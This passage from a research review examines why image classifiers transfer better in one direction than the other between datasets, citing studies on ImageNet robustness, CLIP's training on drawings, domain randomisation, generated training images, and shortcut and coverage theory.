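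Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Most techniques intended to increase robustness did little on natural shifts such as ObjectNet. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several of these shifts, and the gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and some networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. A network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had an effective robustness of −0.2 points, so a large number of images alone was not enough.

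### Where the line fails

Under some shifts, there is no clear linear relationship between accuracy in the original setting and accuracy in the new one. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue image patches for detecting breast cancer, Miller and colleagues trained classifiers on slides from some hospitals and tested them on slides from another. Classifiers with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals scored from 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Patches from the same slide look much alike, so the test set may contain far less information than its size suggests. In an artificial version of this problem, filling the test set with near-copies of a few images made the scores much more variable. The courtroom clips have the same weakness, because a few people appear in many of them.

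Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relation, and the line then accounted for only 44% of the variance. When the noise had the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the images, the line accounted for 93%. This fits the mathematical model, in which the line depends on the spread of the data keeping its shape.

When accuracy on wildlife photographs from new cameras was plotted against accuracy on photographs from familiar cameras, classifiers pretrained on ImageNet fell on a different line from those trained only on the wildlife photographs. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet shows animals from more camera angles, which would help with cameras in new places. On satellite images, which all look straight down, classifiers fell on the same line with or without ImageNet pretraining.

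The choice of test images can also make the relationship between accuracy on the original test set and accuracy on the new one nonlinear. ImageNet-A contains only images that a particular ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers weaker than that network scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while accuracy rose steeply among stronger ones.

### What the line can show about direction

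In these charts, all the classifiers on a line were trained on the same dataset, and the other dataset is used only for testing. The line alone therefore cannot separate the effect of training on a different dataset from the effect of harder test images.

Networks trained on CIFAR-10 do worse on CIFAR-10.2, a later re-creation of the dataset. Miller and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet instead, limiting their answers to CIFAR-10's ten classes. These networks also did worse on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10, but the difference was smaller. Part of the usual drop therefore comes from training on CIFAR-10, and part from the re-creation being harder for networks of the time.

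The same method could test whether transfer is asymmetric. Researchers would plot three groups of classifiers on one chart: one trained on laboratory data, one on field data and one on neither. The line through the third group would show how much harder one test set is than the other. If the laboratory group lay further from this line than the field group, laboratory training would have made its classifiers more dependent on their own setting. Unequal dataset sizes, the main confound in the comparisons of leaves and faces, would not matter provided that extra training data moved classifiers along their line without shifting it, as it did in Miller and colleagues' tests.

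### Drawings in the training data of CLIP

CLIP, one of the contrastive models in the leaf tests, learned from a vast collection of captioned web images. It did much better than ImageNet classifiers on sketches, paintings and cartoons, and many researchers took this as evidence that it could recognise objects in styles it had not trained on. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues report in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) that Fang and colleagues had traced CLIP's robustness in 2022 to the makeup of its training data, and had found that the amount of data, the captions and the training objective mattered little. This left open whether CLIP had learned to recognise drawings from varied photographs or had seen many drawings during training.

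An earlier study removed training images that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well. But at least 11 million other drawings remained in the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed drawings as a category. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, drawings or unclear cases, counting paintings and graphics as drawings. They then trained classifiers to sort about 200 million images and kept only those classified with high confidence, which left 57 million photographs and 16 million drawings. They also removed photographs from the drawing test sets and drawings from the photograph test sets.

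The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, of CLIP models that they trained from scratch on 57 million images each.

| Training images | Tested on photographs | Tested on drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million drawings | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 41 million photographs, 16 million drawings | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

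A model trained without drawings was less than half as accurate on drawings as the model trained on random web images. The ratio stayed about the same for training sets between 4 million and 57 million images, so more photographs would probably not close the gap. Most of CLIP's apparent transfer to drawings came from having trained on drawings. For any model trained on unfiltered web images, accuracy on drawings doesn't show transfer to a new setting, because the training data already includes drawings.

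Cleaning the test sets lowered the score on drawings of the model trained only on photographs from 22.0% to 17.8%. The mixed models' scores hardly changed, so the cleaned sets were not harder in general. The photographs left in the original sets had made transfer look nearly a quarter better than it was.

Replacing 16 million of the 57 million training photographs with drawings raised accuracy on drawings by 24 points and lowered it on photographs by only one. This suggests a strong asymmetry in favour of drawings as training data if the drawings taught the model something about photographs. However, the loss may also have been small because 41 million photographs were already almost as good as 57 million. Comparing the mixed model with one trained on the same 41 million photographs alone would distinguish these explanations. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report that adding drawings to a fixed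 set of photographs improved accuracy on photographs only slightly, which supports the explanation that 41 million photographs were nearly enough.

They also trained models on drawings alone, but present these results in charts, without exact scores. The largest of these models was trained on 16 million images, compared with 57 million for photographs, and the two collections may contain different objects. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that training on photographs transfers poorly to drawings, but much weaker evidence about transfer from drawings to photographs.

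Effective robustness does not answer the question either. It compares a model's accuracy on drawings with the accuracy expected of an ImageNet classifier that scores the same on photographs. A model trained on drawings does well on drawings and poorly on photographs, so it appears highly robust to drawings simply because it was trained on them.

### Photographs and stylised copies of them

In *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning*, Fu, Dong and Meng (2025) compared two datasets containing the same objects in the same numbers. One held the photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, and the other held a copy of each photograph in the colours and textures of another image. On each dataset, they trained a masked autoencoder, a network that learns without labels by filling in hidden parts of images. They then added a simple classifier to each network, apparently trained on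 the same dataset as the network, and tested it on both datasets. The table shows accuracy in per cent after 1,600 passes through the training data.

| | Tested on photographs | Tested on stylised copies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on photographs | 70.30 | 12.57 |
| Trained on stylised copies | 44.65 | 26.21 |

The directions compare as follows.

| Measure | Photographs to stylised | Stylised to photographs | Better direction |
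|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cross score | 12.57 | 44.65 | Stylised to photographs |
| Drop from the source's in-domain score | 57.73 | −18.44 | Stylised to photographs |
| Gap to the target's own model | 13.64 | 25.65 | Photographs to stylised |
| Relative transfer score | 0.48 | 0.64 | Stylised to photographs |

Fu and colleagues saved the networks at eight points during training, and each of the four measures favours the same direction at all eight. As with PlantVillage and PlantDoc, the gap gives a different result from the other measures because one target is much easier, in this case the photographs. Even the network trained on stylised copies scored 18 points higher on photographs than on stylised copies.

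Dataset size, class balance and missing classes cannot explain the difference in relative scores, so this is one of the clearest signs of a real asymmetry. But it is a single comparison with one kind of network, and the stylised copies contain less information than the photographs.

With further training, one of the same networks improved in-domain but became slightly less accurate out-of-domain. Between passes 1,000 and 1,600, the network trained on photographs improved from 69.32% to 70.30% on photographs but fell from 13.23% to 12.57% on stylised copies. Fu and colleagues conclude that long training makes the network rely more on texture. However, if the test set has ImageNet's usual 50 images per class, the fall is only 33 images out of 5,000, and repeated training runs would be needed to confirm it.

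### Schematic and naturalistic images in DomainNet

Fu and colleagues also used part of DomainNet to test whether the direction of transfer matters. DomainNet shows the same object classes in six styles. They called clip art, infographics and quick line drawings (Quickdraw) schematic, and photographs, paintings and detailed sketches naturalistic. They trained on one group and tested on the other, then did the reverse. Their own method, HyGDL, averaged 26.1% accuracy from schematic to naturalistic images and 29.3% in the other direction. They describe the first result as a failure to generalise and attribute it to Quickdraw, which they say has too little texture and context for the network to learn from.

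Their results for other methods do not support a general asymmetry. Of the twelve methods in their comparison, six did better in one direction and six in the other. The next table shows average accuracy for five of them and for all twelve. The last column leaves out Quickdraw as a target.

| Method | Schematic to naturalistic | Naturalistic to schematic | Naturalistic to schematic, without Quickdraw |
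|---|---|---|---|
| HyGDL | 26.1 | 29.3 | 37.6 |
| MAE w/bss (masked autoencoder) | 22.1 | 25.6 | 33.6 |
| SimCLR V2 | 28.6 | 23.1 | 28.5 |
| DARLING | 30.0 | 23.9 | 28.0 |
| CycleMAE | 58.8 | 47.2 | 56.6 |
| Average of all twelve | 29.4 | 26.7 | 32.5 |

Averaged over all twelve methods, transfer works better from schematic to naturalistic images, the opposite of what Fu and colleagues found for HyGDL. Without Quickdraw, one of the three targets, the average is higher in the other direction. Quickdraw is hard for every method, and HyGDL scores only 12.5% on it. The comparison lacks the in-domain scores needed to calculate the gap to the target's own model or the relative transfer score.

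The better direction seems to depend on the method, as it did for leaf photographs in AgriPath. With Quickdraw excluded as a target, HyGDL scores 11 points higher when trained on naturalistic images and tested on schematic ones than in the opposite direction, while SimCLR V2 does equally well in both. HyGDL learns partly by reconstructing images, which fits the explanation that line drawings give it too little to learn from. CycleMAE also reconstructs images but does slightly better from schematic to naturalistic images. However, it had already learned from photographs, because it started from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

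### Variety in lighting, materials and viewpoints

Madan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Generalization by Mimicking the Human Visual Diet*, changed one property of an image at a time, whereas the comparisons of styles change many at once. They rebuilt 1,288 real rooms as three-dimensional computer models and rendered images of their furniture and other objects. For each of three kinds of variation (lighting, surface materials and camera viewpoint), they made five sets of images that did not overlap. One set, for example, used 50 materials that appeared in none of the others. They kept one set for testing and trained networks on one to four of the others.

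The total number of training images stayed the same, but a network trained on four sets saw more variety. Madan and colleagues edited photographs of objects on a turntable to change the lighting and materials, then repeated the experiment with them. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on the unseen set.

| Kind of variation | Rendered rooms, one set | Rendered rooms, four sets | Turntable photographs, one set | Turntable photographs, four sets |
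|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Materials | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Viewpoint | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.75 |

This is direct evidence that variety helps even when the number of images stays the same. The leaf and face studies could not show this because their more varied datasets were usually also larger. Performance improved less for viewpoint than for materials, and viewpoint remained the hardest kind of variation on both datasets.

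The benefit was mostly specific to the kind of variation in training. For example, networks trained on varied lighting were worse at recognising objects from new viewpoints than networks trained on varied viewpoints. Training on the matching kind of variation was always best, and in most mismatches the loss was 10% or more. Madan and colleagues use "asymmetric diversity" to mean only that the variation in training differs from the variation in testing. They compare each mismatch with matching training, but do not ask whether transfer from lighting to viewpoint works better than the reverse.

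Editing existing images worked less well than collecting varied ones. In the viewpoint tests, the varied training set had 3,750 images from each of four sets, while the other had 15,000 images from one set, edited with random rotations, scaling and contrast changes. For both lighting and materials, networks trained on edited images from one set did worse than those trained on images from four sets. Networks also did worse on new materials when trained on rendered rooms restyled to match other images than when trained on rooms rendered with more materials.

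Madan and colleagues also argue that an object's surroundings help a network recognise it in new conditions, whereas researchers working with leaves usually treat the background as a harmful shortcut. Their network takes both the object and the whole room as input. Blurring the room lowered its accuracy from 0.98 to 0.94 under new lighting, from 0.94 to 0.83 with new materials and from 0.83 to 0.76 from new viewpoints. The same rooms seem to appear in both the training and test sets, so the network may partly have learned which objects belong in which room, which would help less in a room it was not trained on.

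Their comparison of ordinary networks with and without the surroundings is less convincing. They report that, with all networks trained on four sets, adding the surroundings raised a ResNet's accuracy from 0.85 to 0.95 for lighting, from 0.64 to 0.83 for materials and from 0.63 to 0.72 for viewpoint. But the three lower figures match their results for a ResNet trained on one set. When trained on four sets, the ResNet that saw only the object reached 0.94, 0.89 and 0.73. If those are the right figures for comparison, adding the surroundings made almost no difference for lighting and viewpoint and lowered accuracy for materials.

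## Simulated training data that transfers to the real world

A simulation gives researchers more control than any laboratory. They choose every object, lamp and camera angle, and the program supplies exact labels. This control does not by itself seem to make training data transfer badly. Some classifiers trained on simulated images fail on photographs, but others match or beat classifiers trained on real photographs, usually when the designers varied the simulated conditions widely.

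Simulated images come from two kinds of program. A renderer draws a three-dimensional scene that the designer has specified in full. A text-to-image generator makes a picture from a written prompt, and everything the prompt doesn't specify depends on what the generator learned from existing images.

### How domain randomisation works

Domain randomisation is the deliberate variation of everything in a simulated image that should not affect the label. The designer takes four steps.

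1. List the nuisance factors, such as texture, light, camera position and background.
2. Choose a range of values for each factor, often much wider than anything in real life.
3. For each training image, draw a new value of every factor independently of the label, then render the scene.
4. Train a network on the rendered images and test it on photographs.

If the background N is sampled independently of the label Y, then P(Y | N) = P(Y), so the background does not help predict the label and a network cannot use it as a shortcut. But a background that never changes also meets this condition. A network trained on leaves against one grey sheet cannot use the sheet to tell diseases apart, but it has not been trained to ignore soil or grass either. The third step therefore needs backgrounds that are varied as well as independent of the label.

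Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, gave the first clear demonstration of this transfer, although their network located objects and did not classify them. It estimated the coordinates of a simple shape, such as a cone or cube, from an image of a table. The simulated training images looked nothing like photographs. Every surface had a random colour, gradient or checked pattern, and the lights, the camera and up to ten distracting objects also varied.

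On 480 webcam photographs, the networks located the objects to within 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using their estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Pretraining on real photographs was unnecessary when there were enough rendered images.

The team then removed one kind of variation at a time. Without distracting objects in training, the average error on cluttered tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Without camera variation, the error for an object alone on the table rose from 1.3 to 2.0 cm. Accuracy also fell sharply when 10,000 training images shared fewer than 1,000 textures. Random image noise made almost no difference. The test was easy in some respects because the real camera stayed in one place and the simulated camera roughly matched its position.

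### Randomised and realistic simulation compared

Designers can also try to copy the real world as closely as possible. *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues, 2018) compared the two approaches on KITTI, a collection of street photographs taken from a car. One training set was Virtual KITTI, a realistic simulation of KITTI's own scenes. The other showed cars with random textures among floating shapes, in front of unrelated photographs. The table shows how three car detectors performed on 500 real images, measured by average precision, which combines precision and recall into a score out of 100.

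| Detector | Trained on randomised simulation | Trained on realistic simulation | Lead of randomised simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 46.3 | 36.1 | 10.2 |
| R-FCN | 71.5 | 64.6 | 6.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 78.1 | 79.7 | −1.6 |

Two of the three detectors did better when trained on randomised images than on realistic ones, even though the realistic images imitated the test scenes. Both columns use the same test photographs, so the difficulty of the photographs cannot explain the difference. Dataset size might explain it, because there were 100,000 randomised images and only 2,500 realistic ones. In a separate test, the accuracy of pretrained networks levelled off at about 10,000 randomised training images, so most of the 100,000 probably added little, but 2,500 is below that point. The team also stopped training when the score on the test photographs stopped improving and reported the best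 result, which makes all six figures somewhat optimistic.

The same team used a fourth network to measure the effect of each kind of variation. It scored 73.7 with full randomisation, 67.6 with fixed lighting and 69.0 without random textures on the cars. These drops are easier to interpret than the comparison with Virtual KITTI because only one property of the renders changed each time.

Training on real photographs from another collection does not always work better than training on simulated images. A detector trained on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs that includes cars, scored only 56.1 on KITTI, although different labelling rules may account for some of the loss. *Play and Learn* (2016) found a smaller difference between the two sources for networks that label every part of a street scene. On Cityscapes, another collection of real street photographs, a network trained on video-game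 images reached an average accuracy of 56%, and one trained on a different real dataset reached 60%.

### Control and narrowness

A dataset is controlled if the researcher sets the conditions, and narrow if the conditions do not vary. These properties often occur together because researchers who can control a condition, such as lighting, usually hold it constant. But they are separate properties, and the earlier cases include datasets with all four combinations.

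| | Conditions vary little | Conditions vary widely |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher sets the conditions | PlantVillage leaves on plain backgrounds | Randomised renders, ObjectNet |
| Researcher does not set them | Aff-Wild2's successive frames of the same faces | AffectNet's faces from web searches |

*SynGallery* (Bartkowiak, Markil and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the two properties separately. The task was to identify paintings in the Metropolitan Museum of Art from visitors' snapshots. The museum's studio photographs are real, controlled and narrow, since nearly all show the painting from the front under even light. The team pasted these photographs onto canvases in simulated galleries and rendered each painting from five angles, with random walls, lamps, frames and sometimes glass. The renders are as controlled as the studio photographs but far more varied.

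The table shows results on 148 visitor photographs, with 4,898 paintings as possible matches. The score is global average precision, which is higher when the correct answers are also the most confident ones.

| Training images | Number of images | Score | Correct out of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studio photographs | 12,403 | 67.18 | 104 |
| Renders | 12,403 | 73.47 | 111 |
| Renders, all five angles | 24,490 | 74.38 | 112 |
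| Renders, all five angles, nothing else randomised | 24,490 | 73.78 | 111 |
| Renders, three angles | 14,694 | 74.31 | 112 |
| Renders, front view only | 4,898 | 68.55 | 104 |

With equal numbers of images, the varied set of renders beat the narrower set of real images, though its lead of seven photographs out of 148 could be chance. On the full benchmark of 1,003 visitor photographs, which includes these 148 and many objects other than paintings, the renders led by 551 to 523.

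Most of the benefit seems to come from varying the viewing angle. Front-view renders did no better than studio photographs, and randomising the walls and lamps added little. But the front-view set is only a fifth the size of the full one, so its lower score may be partly due to having fewer images. Rendering each painting from the front in five different galleries would test this by making the sets the same size. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), which tests robot controllers rather than classifiers, also reports the largest gains from varying the camera position and table height, and the best results from varying all five of its factors together.

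Randomisation helps only if it leaves the evidence for the label intact. When Bartkowiak and colleagues added blur, sensor noise and compression to the renders, the score fell by 3.8 points, even though visitors' photographs have the same defects. They suggest that these effects destroyed the brushwork and other fine details that distinguish one painting from another.

In an earlier experiment with shop products, *Synthetic dataset generation for object-to-model deep learning in industrial applications* (2019) also compared training on photographs with training on renders made from them. Researchers took 60 photographs of each product and built a three-dimensional model from 30 to 40 of them. A classifier trained on the photographs, with standard image edits to add variety, was right 64.5% of the time in ordinary surroundings, far less often than one trained on renders of the models. Both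 classifiers started from much the same photographs, so the renders' advantage came from the new conditions the renderer could add.

Training on simulated data can also prepare a classifier for training on real data. In *From Simulation to Reality*, Bird, Faria and colleagues (2020) trained twelve networks to recognise six kinds of scene in images from a game engine, then continued training them on photographs. Before any training on photographs, these networks were on average 38 percentage points more accurate than networks without the simulated training. After training on photographs, nine of the twelve were still more accurate, but the best one led its counterpart by less than one percentage point (89.16% to 88.27%). The team did not test transfer from photographs to game images.

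### Generated images in both directions

None of these studies of rendered images ran the reverse test, training a classifier on photographs and testing it on renders. Several studies of generated images ran the equivalent test. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) used 13 text-to-image generators to make 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, with only the class name as a prompt. They trained a ResNet-50 on each generator's images. The table gives the ResNet-50's accuracy, in per cent, for six of the generators.

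| Training images | Tested on photographs | Tested on new images from the same source |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 73.0 | 73.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | 30.5 | 83.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4 | 92.6 |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| Lumina 2.0 (2025) | 24.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9 | 97.9 |

Newer image generators make more convincing pictures but were mostly worse sources of training data. The relative transfer score falls from 0.62 for the oldest generator to 0.14 for Qwen-Image. Adamkiewicz and colleagues attribute much of this drop to newer generators producing a narrower range of images. Given only a class name, they tend to put one clear object in the centre of a plain or blurred background, so many real photographs resemble no generated image.

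In the other direction, classifiers trained on photographs did comparatively well on the generated images, and the asymmetry grew with newer generators. The study shows these scores only in a chart. Part of the asymmetry must arise because generated images are easier to classify, since a classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures correctly classifies 97.9% of new ones.

An older paper, *How good is my GAN?* (Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari, 2018), allows a firmer comparison. It tested both directions with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier type of image generator. With the best GAN on ImageNet, classifiers trained on generated images were 9.3% accurate on photographs, while classifiers trained on photographs were 39.5% accurate on generated images. Classifiers trained on photographs reached 59.1% on photographs, so the relative score for the first direction is 0.16. The paper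 does not report how well a classifier trained on generated images did on new ones, but its accuracy cannot have exceeded 100%, so the relative score for the second direction is at least 0.395. The asymmetry in relative scores therefore remains however easy the generated images are to classify. Either direction could have the larger gap in percentage points, because the gap is 49.8 for the first and could be anything up to 60.5 for the second.

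Shmelkov and colleagues also showed how a lack of variety can produce such an asymmetry. They added slight noise to the real CIFAR-10 training images and treated the results as generated images. When they cut this set from 50,000 images to a random 5,000, classifiers trained on it fell from 91% to 80% accuracy on real images. Classifiers trained on real images still scored 95% on the noisy ones. Unrealistic pixels had the opposite effect. When the team replaced up to 20% of the pixels with black or white dots, training on the damaged images worked almost as well as before, but the accuracy of classifiers trained on clean images fell from 82% to 15% on the damaged ones. A narrow dataset is thus poor training data, even if classifiers trained on real images do well on it. Varied images can be good training data even when they are so unrealistic that those classifiers fail on them, which seems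 to be the case for Tobin's garish renders.

Better prompts can restore some of the variety. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues used detailed captions of real training photographs as prompts, accuracy on photographs rose and the asymmetry shrank. However, these captions contain information about the real dataset that a designer without photographs would not have.

Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026), in *GenSyn10*, varied their prompts by randomly combining subtypes, scenes, camera angles, lighting and actions, without using photographs. They generated 60,000 small images in CIFAR-10's ten classes. They tested 17 networks trained on real images on the generated ones, then fine-tuned the networks on the generated images and tested them on real ones. Average accuracy was 89.8% in the first test and 75.7% in the second, and 16 of the 17 networks did better in the first. ResNet-50 scored 84.73% and 52.02%.

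Every network had already learned from real images, so the second test measures how much of that skill the networks retained, not pure synthetic-to-real transfer. Networks trained only on the generated images might well score lower, so the true asymmetry could be larger. The one exception, a vision transformer that scored 92.77% and 95.12%, may have forgotten less.

Synthetic training worked better in a small study of animal health. *Generating Synthetic Wildlife Health Data from Camera Trap Imagery* (2026) reports a classifier trained on 553 synthetic images of healthy and visibly unwell animals. It had an AUROC of 0.854 on 70 real photographs. But the photographs of healthy animals came from a research collection and those of unwell animals came from online forums, so differences between the sources may have raised the score, as they did in the fake-review experiments.

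### Where simulation falls short

Randomisation cannot prepare a network for a factor that the designer leaves out. Tremblay and colleagues placed their cars at random, so the networks never learned how parked cars line up along a street. They suggest this is why detectors trained on randomised images made more false detections than those trained on realistic ones when set to find nearly every car. The same kind of detector scored about 96 when trained on real KITTI images alone, some 18 points higher than when trained on randomised images.

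Simulators also make rendering errors. To find out which matter, Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained some classifiers on depth maps, which show only shape, and others on 9-by-9-pixel patches, which show little but texture. Compared with training on real data, performance dropped much more for the texture classifiers, and detailed captions hardly reduced the drop. A network may even use a rendering error as a shortcut. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) suggests that a few real images help so much because they correct such shortcuts.

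Adding more synthetic training images improves accuracy less and less as the training set grows. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (2023) trained classifiers on images from the generator Imagen and tested them on Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet photographs. Doubling the training set from 500,000 to one million images raised accuracy by 8.7 points, from 42.4% to 51.1%, but the next doubling added only 3.9 points. Where accuracy levels off depends on how varied the generator's images are. In Shmelkov and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, it levelled off at 15,000 to 20,000 images for the best generator and at about 5,000 for a weaker one.

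Training on more renders can also improve a network's accuracy much more in simulation than on real images. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) trained networks to estimate the orientation of a spacecraft. With the same image features, increasing the training set from 4,000 to 28,000 renders reduced the average error on new renders by 0.365 radians. On real images lit by a harsh lamp, the error fell by only 0.076 radians, to 1.986. Random guessing would give about 2.2.

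How designers vary the images seems to matter more than how many they use. In *SynthRender and I-AsSET*, Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues (2026) reached an average precision of 95.1% on photographs of 32 kinds of industrial part, using sets of just 4,000 randomised renders. Results consistently improved when they let the parts fall into place under simulated gravity and varied the lights and materials. *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026) likewise found that more renders alone did not close the gap to real images, while randomisation, a larger detector and 50 labelled photographs all changed the results.

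Real images remain useful even when simulation works well. Tremblay and colleagues' detector, trained on randomised simulated images and then fine-tuned on 6,000 real ones, scored 98.5, about two points more than a detector trained on the real images alone. *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on a mixture of real and synthetic images came close to the best accuracy of real-only training with 13% to 40% fewer real images.

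Developers also need real images for testing. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) trained 90 network designs on generated pictures of bears and big cats. For each generator, designs that made fewer errors on generated images also tended to make fewer on photographs, so synthetic scores can help developers choose a network. But these scores are a poor guide to choosing a generator. In tests by Adamkiewicz and colleagues, training on Qwen-Image's pictures gave one of the highest accuracies on images from the same generator and the lowest on photographs.

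## Why transfer can work better in one direction

Unequal dataset sizes, missing classes and easier targets account for much of the asymmetry in the seven cases, but probably not all. For example, training on stylised copies of photographs had a higher relative transfer score than training on the originals, even though both datasets showed the same objects in the same numbers. Learning theory gives several reasons to expect such differences and predicts when they should disappear or change direction.

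### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects examples of networks that rely on shortcuts. One recognises cows by the grass around them and fails when a cow stands on a beach. A pneumonia classifier had learned to tell hospitals apart, for instance by a metal token visible on the X-rays. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, so the classifier made fairly good predictions without learning much about the disease.

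A small calculation shows how a shortcut can make transfer asymmetric. Suppose half of all leaves are diseased in both the laboratory and the field, and a classifier can use two cues, lesions and background. The lesion cue matches the label for 90% of leaves in both settings. The background cue matches the label for 99% of laboratory leaves, perhaps because the researchers photographed diseased and healthy leaves on different tables. In the field it matches for 50%, so it carries no information there. The two cues are independent given the label.

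The best classifier adds the evidence from the cues as log-odds. A cue that matches the label with probability q has weight ln(q / (1 − q)).

| Cue | Weight in the laboratory | Weight in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion | ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20 | ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20 |
| Background | ln(0.99 / 0.01) = 4.60 | ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 0 |

When the cues disagree in the laboratory, the background outweighs the lesion by 2.40 in log-odds, or odds of 11 to 1, so the best laboratory classifier always follows the background. In the field the background has no weight, so the best classifier follows the lesion. Their accuracies, in per cent, are as follows.

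| | Tested on laboratory data | Tested on field data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on laboratory data | 99 | 50 |
| Trained on field data | 90 | 90 |

Classifiers trained on field data transfer better than those trained on laboratory data by all four measures. For example, when tested on field data, a classifier trained on laboratory data trails one trained on field data by 40 points. In the other direction, the gap is 9 points.

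More laboratory photographs would not help, because the link between background and label is real in that laboratory. Weakening the link would help only if it were weakened enough. If the background agreed with the label for 89% of laboratory leaves, the best classifier would follow the lesion and the asymmetry would vanish. More cues on the leaf would also help. Three independent lesion cues, each 90% reliable, have a combined weight of 6.59 and would outweigh the background whenever all three agreed.

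Among leaves with the same background, the laboratory classifier still gives higher scores to those with the lesion, so its AUROC in the field is 0.70 although its accuracy is 50%. A few labelled field photographs would be enough to correct the two weights. In a real network, this correction works only if the network has learned the lesion cue. In the peach-leaf study, retraining only the final layers was rarely enough.

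### Why networks learn the easier cue first

In the leaf calculation, the background is the better cue in the laboratory. But networks can also come to rely on a shortcut that is worse than the real signal, as LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input in their model is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they are the same. This "exclusive or" (XOR) rule is always right. The third entry is the shortcut, which equals the label for all but a share λ of the inputs, and the remaining entries are random. A network can use the third entry by itself, but it has to combine the first two to get any information about the label from them.

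The analysis covers a two-layer network trained in the usual way, one small batch of examples at a time. The weight on the shortcut grows exponentially at first. Once the network classifies most inputs correctly by a wide margin, those inputs barely change its weights, and the XOR signal remains weak. If λ is small enough, then as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on inputs where the shortcut is right and zero on inputs where it is wrong. This happens even when there are enough training examples for the network to learn the XOR rule if the shortcut were absent.

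This network would be right about half the time in a setting where the third entry is random. A network trained in that setting would learn the XOR rule and almost always be right in both settings. The theorem therefore implies that transfer is strongly asymmetric, even though the first dataset contained a perfect rule.

The proof covers a small network, artificial data and a nearly perfect shortcut. For a shortcut with a fixed error rate, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence. It suggests that the network eventually learns the XOR rule without forgetting the shortcut. In that case, longer training might reduce the asymmetry.

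The chest X-ray study by Hossain and colleagues fits this pattern. On the two collections with the most clearly separated classes, training accuracy started at about 90% to 95% and levelled off after a few passes through the data. On collections with more overlap, it started far lower and rose gradually. The researchers suggest that a network can fit an easy source with a narrow set of features specific to that dataset, while a harder source forces it to learn broader ones. They caution that training speed also depends on dataset size and class balance. The evidence from their five collections that the source mattered at all was also weak.

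### Coverage

Transfer can be asymmetric without any shortcut if one setting includes the conditions of the other but not the reverse. Suppose one number, such as brightness, describes each photograph. Brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in a narrow setting and between 0 and 2 in a wide one. The same brightness always has the same correct label, so this is pure covariate shift.

Photographs have density 1 throughout the narrow setting's range and 1/2 throughout the wide setting's. The density ratio, the target's density divided by the source's, limits how much a classifier's error can grow.

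- From wide to narrow, the ratio is 1 / (1/2) = 2 at most. A classifier with an error of 3% in the wide setting has an error of at most 6% in the narrow one, even if all its mistakes fall between 0 and 1.
- From narrow to wide, the ratio is 1/2 between 0 and 1 but infinite between 1 and 2, where the source has no photographs. A classifier can be perfect in the narrow setting and wrong about half of the wide one.

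The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two distributions differ, has the same asymmetry. It is the average, over the target's inputs, of the logarithm of the density ratio. It equals ln 2, or about 0.69, for transfer from wide to narrow and is infinite for transfer from narrow to wide.

No training method can make up for the missing photographs unless it assumes something about them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that two targets can agree on everything in the source but have different labels in the region the source does not cover. If the two targets have opposite labels throughout that region, any classifier must mislabel at least a quarter of the photographs in one of them.

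An assumption about the labels can change the result completely. Suppose the label changes only once as brightness increases, at 0.5, and a developer knows that there is only one change but not where it is. The developer takes 100 examples from one setting and puts the boundary halfway between the nearest examples on either side of the change. The average error is then about as follows.

| | Tested on narrow setting | Tested on wide setting |
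|---|---|---|
| Trained on narrow setting | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Trained on wide setting | 1% | 0.5% |

The narrow setting is now the better source because it has twice as many examples near the boundary. A classifier trained on narrow data does better in the wide setting than one trained on wide data. However, if the label changed at 1.5, every narrow example would have the same label, and the developer would learn almost nothing about where the boundary was. A narrow laboratory dataset can therefore transfer well if it covers the boundary and the same simple rule holds elsewhere. Density ratios and the Kullback–Leibler divergence do not reflect this possibility because they do not depend on the kind of classifier the developer uses.

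### A bound that is almost symmetric

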